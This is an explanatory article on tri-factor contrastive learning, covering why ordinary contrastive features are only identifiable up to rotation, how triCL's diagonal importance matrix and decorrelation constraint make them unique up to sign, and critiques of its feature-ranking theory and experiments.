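# Tri-factor contrastive learning and its identifiable, ranked features

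## Why can two training runs of contrastive learning produce different features?

Tri-factor contrastive learning (triCL) is a method for training neural networks on unlabeled data, mainly images. Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang of Peking University introduced it in *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (NeurIPS 2023).

Contrastive learning is a standard way of learning from unlabelled images. If the same network is trained twice on the same images, from different random starting weights, the two lists of learned features need not match item by item. Feature 17 of the first run may have no counterpart in the second. The form of the contrastive objective allows this freedom. triCL modifies contrastive learning to remove it, by adding a learned diagonal matrix and a constraint on the features.

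### Contrastive learning on one photograph

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) described a version of contrastive learning called SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph by cropping a random part, resizing it, distorting the colours and blurring the result. Two views of a dog photograph form a positive pair, while a view of the dog and a view of another photograph form a negative pair. Training adjusts the network until positive pairs get similar outputs and negative pairs get dissimilar ones, without using labels such as "dog". Without the colour distortion, a network could match crops of one photograph by colour alone and learn little else, because they usually share a colour distribution.

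The network is an encoder f that maps a view x to a list of k numbers, f(x), where each number is one feature. The similarity between two views x and x′ is measured by the inner product f(x)ᵀf(x′), which is the sum of the products of their corresponding features.

SimCLR's network has a large backbone, which turns the view into 2,048 numbers, and a small projector, which turns those into 128. The loss acts on the projector's output, but after training, Chen and colleagues discard the projector and use the backbone's output. The mathematics below concerns the output the loss acts on, so f means the backbone and projector together. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues keep the projector when they test individual features. They apply their diagonal matrix to the projector's output, which has 256 features for the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 512 for ImageNet-100, a set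 of larger photographs in 100 classes.

### The spectral loss as a matrix problem

SimCLR's loss contains logarithms and exponentials that make its best solutions awkward to write down. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a simpler one that performs about as well in practice:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

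E stands for an average. The first term averages over positive pairs (x, x⁺), and the loss falls as the inner products of their features grow. The second averages over pairs (x, x⁻) of independently drawn views. It squares the inner products, so it is smallest when the two lists of features are at right angles, with inner product zero. Both terms are necessary, because the encoder could lower the first indefinitely by making its outputs larger and could minimize the second by outputting only zeros.

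HaoChen and colleagues analyse this loss through the augmentation graph. Its nodes are all possible views of all possible images. The edge between x and x′ has as its weight p(x, x′), the probability that the two come up together as a positive pair. For a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog the weight is essentially zero, since no photograph yields both. For two nearly identical crops it is positive. Adding up p(x, x′) over all x′ gives p(x), the probability of drawing view x at all. The normalised matrix Ā has one row and one column per view, with entries

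Ā(x, x′) = p(x, x′) / √(p(x) p(x′))

Nobody can store this matrix, because the number of possible views is astronomically large. It serves to describe what the training is aiming at.

Now stack the features into a matrix F with one row per view, where row x is f(x) multiplied by √p(x). The entry of FFᵀ for a pair of views is then √(p(x) p(x′)) f(x)ᵀf(x′). Subtract this from the entry of Ā, square, and sum over all pairs:

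‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = Σ p(x, x′)² / (p(x) p(x′)) − 2 Σ p(x, x′) f(x)ᵀf(x′) + Σ p(x) p(x′) (f(x)ᵀf(x′))²

The first sum does not contain f, so it is a constant. In the second, p(x, x′) weights each pair by its chance of being a positive pair, which makes the sum an average over positive pairs. In the third, p(x) p(x′) is the chance of drawing the two views independently, which makes it an average over negative pairs. Together they are the spectral loss, so

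‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = L(f) + constant

Training with this loss, called spectral contrastive learning (SCL), is therefore a factorisation problem. The goal is to find a matrix F with k columns that makes FFᵀ as close as possible to Ā.

### Where the freedom comes from

Let R be any k × k rotation matrix, mirror reflections included, so that RRᵀ is the identity. Replace F by FR. Then

(FR)(FR)ᵀ = F R Rᵀ Fᵀ = FFᵀ

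and the loss has exactly the same value. If F is a best solution, so is every rotated copy of it.

A classical theorem on approximating matrices, due to Eckart and Young, gives the whole set of best solutions. Let U hold the k eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues (the directions that Ā stretches without turning), and let Σ be the diagonal matrix of those eigenvalues σ₁ to σₖ. Provided σₖ is strictly larger than the next eigenvalue, and the network is flexible enough to produce any features, the best solutions are

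F = U Σ^(1/2) R, for any rotation R

Lemma 4.1 of the triCL paper mistakenly omits the square root of Σ here. Without it, FFᵀ would equal UΣ²Uᵀ, but the best approximation to Ā is UΣUᵀ. HaoChen and colleagues write the square root correctly. The mistake does not affect the argument about R.

A toy case makes the freedom visible. Suppose there are two equally likely photographs, a dog and a cat, and only two possible views, one dog-like and one cat-like. The dog photograph gives the dog-like view nine times in ten and the cat-like view once in ten (say, after a heavy blur), and the cat photograph does the reverse. The diagonal entries of Ā are then 0.82, the other two are 0.18, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.64. With two features, here are two encoders that both reach the lowest possible loss:

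| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, dog-like view | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Run A, cat-like view | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| Run B, dog-like view | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| Run B, cat-like view | 1.27 | 0.14 |

Run B's features are run A's rotated by 45 degrees. In both runs, each view has an inner product of 1.64 with itself and 0.36 with the other view, and the loss is −1.41. But in run A the first feature is constant and the second contrasts dogs with cats, while in run B one feature responds to cats and the other to dogs.

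*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to triCL on non-negative features, gives a one-line proof that the freedom to rotate features extends beyond the spectral loss to nearly every contrastive objective, including SimCLR's. If a loss depends on the features only through inner products f(x)ᵀf(x′), and nothing else constrains them, then applying the same rotation to all features preserves every inner product and therefore the loss.

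All of this concerns perfect minima, which real training never quite reaches, but there is evidence that real models differ in a similar way. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of independently trained models that embed images and text together. Each pair consisted of a CLIP model and either another CLIP model, SigLIP or FLAVA. For photographs of pets, two models' outputs for the same image had a cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both lists to length one) near zero. After the researchers subtracted the average output and applied a single rotation to one model, the similarity rose to about 0.8–0.9. The same rotation, fitted on images only, also aligned the two models' text outputs.

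These models differed in training data and often in architecture, so the comparison is harsher than one between two runs of the same recipe, and those differences may explain some of the mismatch that remains after rotation. Still, a rotation accounted for most of the mismatch. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' statement in the triCL abstract that different starting points may give "totally different features". Individual features can differ completely, but the two full sets carry nearly the same information.

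### When the rotation matters

The difference between runs does not affect results in linear probing, the most common test of a contrastive model. Researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features with labelled data. The classifier multiplies the features by a weight matrix B and picks the class with the highest score. If the features change from F to FR, the weights R⁻¹B give the same scores as before, since FRR⁻¹B = FB. HaoChen and colleagues prove this for any invertible matrix in place of R. In the toy case, the classifier for run A separates the two views perfectly using only feature 2, and the classifier for run B does so by subtracting feature 1 from feature 2.

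Zhang and colleagues say the ambiguity affects k-nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image by the labels of the most similar images. But a rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so every image keeps the same neighbours if all the features are used. The results change only if the two runs differ by a map that also stretches, or if only some features are used.

A search engine over millions of images can save memory and time by storing only 50 of the 512 features for each image. But if the features are arbitrarily rotated, which 50 to keep depends on the training run. In run A of the toy case, keeping only feature 1 would discard everything that separates dogs from cats, while in run B either feature would be enough to separate them.

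The features also become harder to interpret. People interpret a feature by looking at the images on which it takes its largest values. Wang and colleagues did this for a contrastive model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that a single feature could take its largest values on images of very different classes, such as deer and aeroplanes. They consider rotation an important cause. Rotation can produce such mixtures, but the images alone do not rule out other causes.

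### Three grades of identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Neural networks trivially fail this test, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) therefore asked whether the data determine that function instead. They had a practical motive, since nobody has to retrain to reproduce a result if every run gives nearly the same features.

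Zhang and colleagues adopt their notion and add two stricter ones. Each of the three is a relation between two encoders f′ and f*, and an objective has the property if every pair of its best solutions satisfies that relation.

- Linear identifiability: f′(x) = A f*(x) for every input x, with one invertible k × k matrix A.
- Sign identifiability: f′ⱼ(x) = ±f*ⱼ(x) for every input x and every feature j. The features agree one by one and in the same order, and each may have its sign flipped throughout.
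- Exact identifiability: f′(x) = f*(x) for every input x.

Ordinary contrastive learning determines features up to a linear transformation. Roeder and colleagues proved this for a broad family of models that choose the right answer from a set of candidates using an inner product f(x)ᵀg(y), where g is a second encoder for the candidates. If two such models give the same probabilities, their log probability ratios also match, and each ratio gives one linear equation relating f′(x) to f*(x). With enough sufficiently varied candidates, there are as many independent equations as features, and solving them gives the matrix A. In this family, A can be any invertible matrix because g can compensate for its effect on f. The spectral loss uses the same encoder on both sides, so A can only be a rotation.

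Their experiments show trained models approaching this limit. For a contrastive model trained on CIFAR-10 to match the top half of an image to its bottom half, the linear similarity between separately trained copies rose during training, with more data, and with wider networks, from 64 up to 8,192 hidden units. Among four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last hidden layer, to which the theorem applies, was more similar across models than the earlier layers were.

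TriCL's diagonal matrix is meant to take the features from linear to sign identifiability. This includes fixing their order, which is unusual. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, treat order and sign as freedoms that one generally cannot remove, because there is no reasonable rule for numbering the features.

### Reproducible features need not be the true factors

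"Identifiability" has two meanings in this literature. The triCL paper is about feature identifiability, which means that two training runs give the same features. The other meaning is factor recovery, which means that the features match the settings that produced the data, such as the object position and lamp colour that a graphics program uses to render an image. Nelson and colleagues call the first statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability.

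In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied factor recovery, partly on rendered images of this kind. They assume that the true factors are spread evenly over a sphere, that the factors of one image in a positive pair follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around those of the other, and that different factors never give the same image. An encoder that minimises a SimCLR-type loss then recovers the factors up to a rotation. Because that rotation can differ between runs, feature 1 may be one blend of position and colour in the first run and a different blend in the next. In their experiments, the encoder still recovered the factors when the assumptions were badly violated. Nelson and colleagues point out that, for ordinary photographs, nobody can check the assumption about positive pairs without already knowing the factors.

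A method can also produce the same features in every run without isolating position or colour, for example by always returning position plus colour and position minus colour. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, therefore list the triCL paper among studies that relate learned representations to each other rather than to the ground truth. triCL's unique features derive from the eigenvectors of Ā, which depends on how the views are made, so a different cropping rule can lead to a different set of features that is also unique.

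## How does a third factor make the features unique?

In ordinary contrastive learning, rotating the features leaves the loss unchanged because the rotation cancels in the product FFᵀ. triCL places a diagonal matrix S between the two factors. The similarity between two views becomes

f(x)ᵀS f(x′) = s₁f₁(x)f₁(x′) + … + sₖfₖ(x)fₖ(x′)

where s₁ to sₖ are the diagonal entries of S, one non-negative number per feature. Training adjusts these numbers together with the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues call S the importance matrix, since a feature with a larger entry counts for more in the similarity.

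### The loss and the constraint

With this similarity, the spectral loss becomes

L_tri(f, S) = −2 E[f(x)ᵀS f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀS f(x⁻))²]

The features must also be decorrelated:

E[fᵢ(x) fⱼ(x)] = 1 if i = j, and 0 if i ≠ j

Each feature then has mean square 1, and the product of any two different features averages 0. In practice, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for violations,

L_dec(f) = ‖E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] − I‖²

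where I is the identity matrix. The penalty sums the squared errors over all k² pairs of features, and triCL minimises L_tri + L_dec. Barlow Twins, an earlier method that learns without negative pairs, has a similar penalty.

The raw parameters behind S can take any value, and the softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), makes them positive. The definition of triCL also requires s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ. Zhang and colleagues ignore this order during training and sort the features once at the end, by their entries in S. Sorting late is harmless because swapping two features together with their entries doesn't change any similarity.

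### Why only the signs remain free

Theorem 4.5 of the triCL paper states that the best solution is unique up to the sign of each feature if the network can produce any features and the k largest eigenvalues of Ā are all different.

Stack the features into F as before, with row x equal to √p(x) f(x). The expansion that worked for the spectral loss now gives

L_tri(f, S) = ‖Ā − FSFᵀ‖² + constant

Since FᵀF is the sum of p(x) f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all views, it equals E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ], and the decorrelation constraint is simply FᵀF = I.

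FSFᵀ has rank at most k, and by the Eckart–Young theorem the closest such matrix to Ā is UΣUᵀ, built from the top k eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The choice F = U, S = Σ reaches it. This choice also satisfies FᵀF = I, because eigenvectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Both parts of the loss can therefore reach their minimum together, and every best solution must satisfy

FSFᵀ = UΣUᵀ and FᵀF = I

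Multiplying the first equation by F on the right, and using the second, gives

(UΣUᵀ)F = FS

Read column by column, this means that each column of F is an eigenvector of UΣUᵀ, with the matching entry of S as its eigenvalue. The entries of S must therefore be σ₁ to σₖ, and sorting puts them in descending order. Because these eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors for each one lie along a single line, which rules out rotation. Column j of F can only be a multiple of column j of U. The constraint gives both columns length one, which rules out rescaling, so the multiple is +1 or −1:

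fⱼ(x) = ± U(x, j) / √p(x), S = diag(σ₁, …, σₖ)

The theorem as stated omits the condition that σₖ must also be larger than the next eigenvalue, σₖ₊₁. If the two are equal, the last feature can be either eigenvector or a combination of both.

Both S and the constraint are needed to make the features unique. Without the constraint, S could equal the identity, and every rotated solution of SCL would be possible again. The entries of S would also be arbitrary, because doubling a feature and dividing its entry by four changes no similarity. If the constraint held but S were fixed at the identity, F = UR would fit equally well for every rotation R.

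To fix the signs, Zhang and colleagues store a randomly drawn image for each feature, redrawing if the feature is exactly zero on it. For every trained encoder, they flip the feature's sign if it is positive on the stored image, so that it is negative there in all runs. An image on which the feature is nearly zero would be a poor reference, since a small difference between runs could change the sign.

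### The dog and the cat again

In the toy case of the last section, each photograph gives the other's view once in ten, and the eigenvalues of Ā are 1 and 0.64. Up to sign, triCL has one best solution:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-like view | 1 | 1 |
| Cat-like view | 1 | −1 |
| Entry of S | 1 | 0.64 |

Both features have mean square 1, and their product averages (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Each view has similarity 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 with itself and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 with the other view, as in the two SCL runs.

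Rotating these features by 45 degrees gives one feature per animal, with values (√2, 0) on the dog-like view and (0, √2) on the cat-like view. The rotated features are still decorrelated, so the penalty stays at zero. But the similarity between the two views is zero for any diagonal S, while the best fit has a similarity of 0.36. Even with the best S, diag(0.82, 0.82), the loss rises from −1.41 to −1.34.

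This difference of 0.065 is all that favours the correct axes over the rotated ones, and it shrinks quickly as the photographs come to share fewer views:

| Chance of giving the other's view | Eigenvalues of Ā | Extra loss after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 0.64 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 1 and 0.96 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

In the last row, Ā is the identity matrix. The best S is the identity too, and any rotation of the optimal features is also optimal. The theorem does not apply because the eigenvalues of Ā are all equal.

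The same happens with more images. If the views fall into c groups that never share a positive pair, the eigenvalue 1 occurs c times, and the c features that tell the groups apart can rotate freely among themselves. Real photographs may come close to this case. HaoChen and colleagues prove that SCL features classify well when different classes almost never share a view, and they expect this of typical image data. So the conditions that favour accurate classification also make the top eigenvalues nearly equal. Exact equality is unlikely in real data, but when the eigenvalues are close, the loss is almost the same for the right axes as for rotated ones, and imperfect training could produce either.

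### The same features from PCA after training

The axes that triCL finds are already present in a perfectly trained SCL model, hidden by the rotation. Such a model has F = UΣ^(1/2)R. The k × k matrix of average products of its features, called the second-moment matrix, is

M = E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] = FᵀF = RᵀΣR

The eigenvalues of M are σ₁ to σₖ, and its eigenvectors are the columns of Rᵀ. Multiplying F by Rᵀ undoes the rotation and leaves UΣ^(1/2). Dividing each feature j by √σⱼ then gives U, triCL's solution. The eigenvalues of M are the diagonal entries of S.

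Run B of the toy case, where one feature responded mainly to cats and the other to dogs, illustrates this. Its second-moment matrix has 0.82 on the diagonal and 0.18 elsewhere. The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two features, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.64. The sum divided by √2 is 1 on both views. The difference divided by √2 is −0.8 on one view and 0.8 on the other, and dividing again by √0.64 = 0.8 gives −1 and 1.

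The procedure is principal component analysis (PCA) without its usual first step of subtracting the average, which would delete one feature. For any dataset, √p(x) is an eigenvector of Ā with eigenvalue 1, and the corresponding feature has the same value on every image. So in the ideal case, triCL ranks this constant feature first, like feature 1 in the toy case.

Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) had already proved a more general version of this equivalence in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*. They start from the ratio p(x, x′) / (p(x)p(x′)), which measures how much more often two views form a positive pair than chance would produce. The spectral loss is lowest when the inner product f(x)ᵀf(x′) equals this ratio. SimCLR's loss is lowest when the exponential of the inner product equals the ratio up to a constant factor. Applying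 kernel PCA, a form of PCA that works directly from pairwise similarities, to the ratio gives the same functions and eigenvalues as triCL's theorem, with the same caveat about ties.

Their analysis also clarifies what the entries of S measure. For a feature with mean square 1 and eigenvalue σⱼ,

E[(fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x⁺))²] = 2 − 2σⱼ

An "important" feature is therefore one that changes little between two views of the same image. In the toy case, feature 2 changes by 2 in the 18% of positive pairs that contain both views, so its mean squared change is 0.18 × 4 = 0.72, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.64.

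Johnson and colleagues tested the procedure on two artificial tasks for which they could compute the true ratio: points on a grid that share rectangular regions, and handwritten digits from which each view keeps a few randomly chosen pixels. With enough tuning, contrastive training followed by kernel PCA recovered good approximations of the true functions under several losses. Recovery was worse when they constrained the network's output, for instance by reducing its dimension or fixing its length. It was also worse when views kept more pixels, because views of different digits then overlap less and more eigenvalues lie close to 1. In that case they recovered fewer functions even when they applied kernel PCA to the exact ratio, without a trained network, so part of the difficulty comes from the small gaps between eigenvalues.

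triCL builds into training a step that a user could carry out afterwards, at the cost of one pass over the images and the diagonalisation of a matrix with a few hundred rows. Even building it in had a precedent. Johnson and colleagues also trained a single network to output the separate functions directly, by adapting NeuralEF, an existing method for decomposing similarity functions. Zhang and colleagues call triCL the first contrastive learning algorithm with exact feature identifiability. That may be right in the narrow sense, since the adapted NeuralEF objective uses only positive pairs, but the same unique features were available before.

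### A test on random matrices

Zhang and colleagues checked the uniqueness claim on a synthetic problem because random training methods usually miss the exact optimum. They generated a random 5000 × 3000 matrix to stand in for Ā and approximated it at rank 256, with two factors (FGᵀ) and with three (FSGᵀ). For each form, they computed ten solutions and measured the distances between their F matrices. The average distance was 101.79 with two factors and 0 with three.

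The zero distance was guaranteed, because the three-factor solutions came from singular value decomposition, a standard algorithm that returns the decomposition in the theorem, followed by the sign rule. Repeating this on the same matrix gives the same answer. The size of the two-factor distance means little, because multiplying F by a constant and dividing G by it leaves FGᵀ unchanged but can make the distance as large or small as one likes. The test confirms the algebra but involves no neural network, and none of the paper's experiments with trained networks compares the features of two triCL runs.

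### Extensions to SimCLR and CLIP

The expression f(x)ᵀS f(x′) can replace the inner product in other losses. For SimCLR, whose loss is known as InfoNCE, Zhang and colleagues propose

−E[log( exp(f(x)ᵀS f(x⁺)) / E[exp(f(x)ᵀS f(x⁻))] )] + L_dec(f)

The triCL paper does not prove that the best features under the InfoNCE loss are unique. The earlier proof requires the loss to be a squared distance to Ā, so that the Eckart–Young theorem gives the best fit. For InfoNCE, the ideal value of f(x)ᵀS f(x′) is the logarithm of Johnson and colleagues' ratio, plus a term that depends only on x. That logarithm is minus infinity for two views that never occur together, and no finite features can produce that value. The second half of the proof would still work if all best solutions had the same similarities, but nobody has shown that they do. Applying kernel PCA after training therefore has a theoretical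 basis for SimCLR that triCL lacks.

The extension to CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, does have a proof. It uses two encoders, f_A for images and f_B for text, with a shared S and a decorrelation penalty for each encoder. The matrix to approximate now has a row per image and a column per caption, and its singular vectors replace the eigenvectors. If the singular values are distinct, both encoders are unique up to sign. Flipping the sign of an image feature also flips the matching text feature, so one stored reference per pair is enough to fix both signs. The proof covers a squared loss like the spectral one, but not the form of InfoNCE that CLIP itself trains with.

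Zhang and colleagues also write down a version for BYOL, which learns from positive pairs only, again without a proof.

### A competing diagonal matrix

The most detailed published criticism of triCL comes from Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, who work on factor recovery. Their own method, AnInfoNCE, also learns a diagonal matrix, but its entries λⱼ weight the differences between features:

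d(x, x′) = Σ λⱼ (fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′))²

The loss is InfoNCE with −d(x, x′) as the similarity, and the encoder's outputs have length one. Multiplying out the square in −d(x, x′) gives twice triCL's weighted inner product, minus one term that depends only on x and another that depends only on x′.

The weights are meant to describe how the views arise. Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that all true factors vary equally between the two views of a positive pair. In practice, colour distortion changes an object's colour a lot but barely changes its shape. Rusak and colleagues therefore give each factor its own concentration, which is high if the factor stays nearly fixed between views. They keep Zimmermann and colleagues' other assumptions and prove that the best encoder recovers the true factors up to rotations among factors with equal concentration.

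Their proof resembles triCL's. Unequal weights exclude the rotations that equal weights would allow, and the fixed length of the outputs replaces triCL's decorrelation condition. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2023) indicates that much depends on this fixed length. It studies several contrastive losses with encoders that have no such restriction. When the factors vary between views in a Gaussian-like way, the losses determine them only up to a linear map and a shift, and separating individual factors is provably impossible, although it is possible with several other distributions.

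Rusak and colleagues, like Reizinger and colleagues, note that triCL relates encoders only to each other. However, triCL's theorem requires no assumption about how the images arose beyond distinct eigenvalues, whereas recovering the factors does depend on such assumptions, as the work of Matthes and colleagues illustrates. Rusak and colleagues also describe triCL's result as a linear relation between encoders, f₁(x) = A f₂(x), but Theorem 4.5 gives a stronger result, equality up to sign.

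They also point out that the theorem requires the decorrelation penalty to be exactly zero. In the ideal case it is, without increasing the rest of the loss, but a real network may have to accept a higher value of one term to lower the other. Batch size is another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues train with batches of 256 images, and their ImageNet-100 model has 512 features. A second-moment matrix computed from one view of each image in a batch has rank at most 256, so it cannot equal the 512 × 512 identity matrix.

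The last objection, from Rusak and colleagues, is that the published code applies the scale parameters to only half of the terms in the loss. They do not know how this affects the results. If they are right, the trained networks minimised something other than ‖Ā − FSFᵀ‖² plus the penalty, so the theorem does not directly describe them.

Rusak and colleagues also compared the two methods on synthetic data with 20 true factors. In one setting all factors had a concentration of 100, and in the other, half had 15 and half had 250. They scored each method by how well a linear map from its learned features could predict the true factors. AnInfoNCE trained more steadily and scored higher in both settings, especially the second. However, the data followed AnInfoNCE's assumptions, and rotating the features doesn't change the score. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether triCL's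 features are the same in every run, as Zhang and colleagues set out to guarantee.

On real images, AnInfoNCE kept more information than InfoNCE about how the views had been altered, but it classified less accurately. With a linear classifier on the backbone's output, accuracy was 90.9% for InfoNCE and 88.4% for AnInfoNCE on CIFAR-10, and 68.2% and 59.0% on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the way practitioners make views. On rendered images with known factors, both losses reached perfect class accuracy when the researchers made views by changing the factors directly. When they used ordinary image alterations, InfoNCE stayed at 100% and AnInfoNCE fell to 84%. Cropping and distorting an image apparently changes its factors in ways that a single weight per factor cannot describe.

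## Does the learned ranking pick out the useful features?

A search engine that stores only 50 of 512 features per image must choose which ones to keep. With triCL, it can keep those with the largest entries in S. In the ideal case these entries are the eigenvalues of Ā, so the ranking reflects how much each feature helps to reconstruct Ā. A feature can help a great deal with that reconstruction and still be useless for telling dogs from cats.

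### What the ranking measures

With all k features, the factorisation error ‖Ā − FSFᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues after the k-th, σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …. The columns of F are orthogonal, so each feature reduces the error independently of the others, and dropping feature i raises the error by exactly σᵢ², which is the feature's "importance" in triCL.

In the dog-and-cat toy case, dropping feature 2 raises the error by 0.64² = 0.41, and dropping feature 1 raises it by 1. A user who can keep only one feature would therefore choose feature 1, which is constant, and lose the distinction between the animals.

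The constant feature ranks first on every dataset. It corresponds to the eigenvector √p(x), whose eigenvalue is 1:

Σ Ā(x, x′) √p(x′) = Σ p(x, x′) / √p(x) = p(x) / √p(x) = √p(x)

The sums run over x′. No eigenvalue σ can be larger than 1, since the corresponding feature's mean squared change between two views is 2 − 2σ, which cannot be negative.

In practice this wastes only one place out of 50. It is also unclear whether trained networks learn the constant feature. Zhang and colleagues show the ImageNet-100 images with the largest values on each of the ten most and ten least important features, and they find the images for the most important features more alike in content. They do not mention a constant feature, for which the choice of images would be arbitrary.

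### Stable features and useful features

Below the constant feature, the ranking favours features that change little between two views of the same image. Johnson and colleagues prove that this preference is sensible when almost nothing is known about the task. Suppose the target's mean squared change between views is at most ε. The square of its component along feature i is then at most ε / (2 − 2σᵢ). This limit is 2.5ε for σᵢ = 0.8 and 0.83ε for σᵢ = 0.4, so the higher-ranked feature can account for more of the target. Among all sets of d features, the top d give the smallest squared error for a linear prediction of the worst such target.

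That is a worst-case guarantee. A particular task may depend entirely on a feature far down the list, and Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how this can happen in *Views Can Be Deceiving*. They consider images with a class to be recognised and a "spurious" attribute, such as two types of bird photographed on land or on water, with all four combinations equally common. They work out the eigenvectors for a simplified augmentation graph in which the weight between two views depends only on whether they share a class and whether they share an attribute.

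To put numbers on it, suppose that the second view in a positive pair matches the first in both bird and background 70% of the time, in background only 20%, in bird only 8%, and in neither 2%. The eigenvalue for the background is then 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.80, and the others follow in the same way:

| Feature | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Background (land or water) | 0.80 |
| Type of bird | 0.56 |
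| Whether bird and background match | 0.44 |

Keeping the top two features preserves the background and loses the bird.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested which kind of link is stronger. They trained classifiers to tell two groups of images apart, then tested them on altered copies, using the error as a measure of how often the alterations make an image from one group look like one from the other. On all four datasets they measured, the alterations linked images with the same spurious attribute but different classes more strongly than images with the same class but different attributes, which is the condition under which the attribute outranks the class.

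Two studies of trained networks support the same conclusion by examining the singular values of the feature matrix. For an ideal SCL model, the squares of these values are the entries of S. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) uses Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the type of image corruption is correlated with the class. Its analysis suggests that the spurious attribute lies in directions with large singular values and the class in directions with smaller ones. In *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues attribute such failures to an early reliance on the dominant singular directions. None of these three works trained triCL, but their findings suggest that its ranking would be wrong for the task.

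### A bound for keeping m of k features

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that the top features classify well. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns the error rate of the best linear classifier on the features. With all k features, SCL and triCL have the same error, since the classifier can absorb the linear map between them. With only the top m features, triCL's error is at most

c₁ (σ²ₘ₊₁ + σ²ₘ₊₂ + …) + c₂ α

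where α is the probability that a view has a different label from its original image, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. For m features picked at random from SCL, the expression in brackets becomes

(1 − m/k)(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) + σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

The proof constructs a linear classifier that approximates a simple averaging rule. The rule guesses a view's label by averaging the labels of the views it forms positive pairs with. It goes wrong only to the extent that altering an image changes its label, which gives the term in α. Multiplying by Ā performs the averaging. A linear classifier on m features can approximate this by replacing Ā with FₘFₘᵀ, where Fₘ holds the chosen columns, so its extra error depends on the distance between the two matrices. When triCL's top m features are rescaled, which a linear classifier can do through its weights, the squared distance is the sum of the squares of the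 omitted eigenvalues.

If k = 4 and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, with the rest zero, their squares are 1, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which sum to 1.84. Keeping the top two leaves out 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Keeping a random two leaves out half of the total on average, or 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the smaller bound that triCL "admits a smaller error" on a subset of features, but a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, because the true errors can lie anywhere below their bounds. In the bird example, the top two features leave out 0.51 and a random two leave out 1.07, so the theorem gives the top two the smaller bound. Yet the top two are a constant and the background, and a classifier using only those can do no better than guess the type of bird, while half of all random pairs include the feature for the type of bird and allow perfect classification.

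The bounds are also very loose. The appendix gives c₁ = 32 and c₂ = 80. In the example with four eigenvalues, the first term alone is 6.4 for the top two features and 29.4 for a random two, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the omitted sum is below 1/32 (about 0.03) and the label-change probability is below 1.25%.

Real photographs are unlikely to meet the first requirement. Johnson and colleagues cite an argument that different images share almost no views under standard alterations, which puts many eigenvalues very close to 1. In the extreme case of 1,000 photographs with no shared views, Ā has 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1, and 256 features leave out eigenvalues that sum to 744.

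The formula for random SCL features also contains a slip. It treats each feature as a single eigenvector whose removal loses σᵢ², but Lemma 4.1 of the same paper allows any rotation, so a typical SCL feature is a mixture of all k eigenvectors. For randomly rotated features, the average in the four-eigenvalue example is 0.83 instead of 0.92. Mixing can only lower this average, so the formula is still a valid upper bound. The slip exaggerates the advantage of ranking, but the top m eigenvectors still give the smallest possible factorisation error, by the Eckart–Young theorem.

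### Tests on photographs

The theory doesn't settle whether the ranking picks out the useful features, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues used triCL to train a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They trained for 200 passes over the data on the two CIFAR sets and 400 on ImageNet-100.

Zhang and colleagues first looked at S, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. More of the top 50 features had sizeable entries on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The smallest entries were similar on all three datasets, and the researchers interpret most of the corresponding features as noise.

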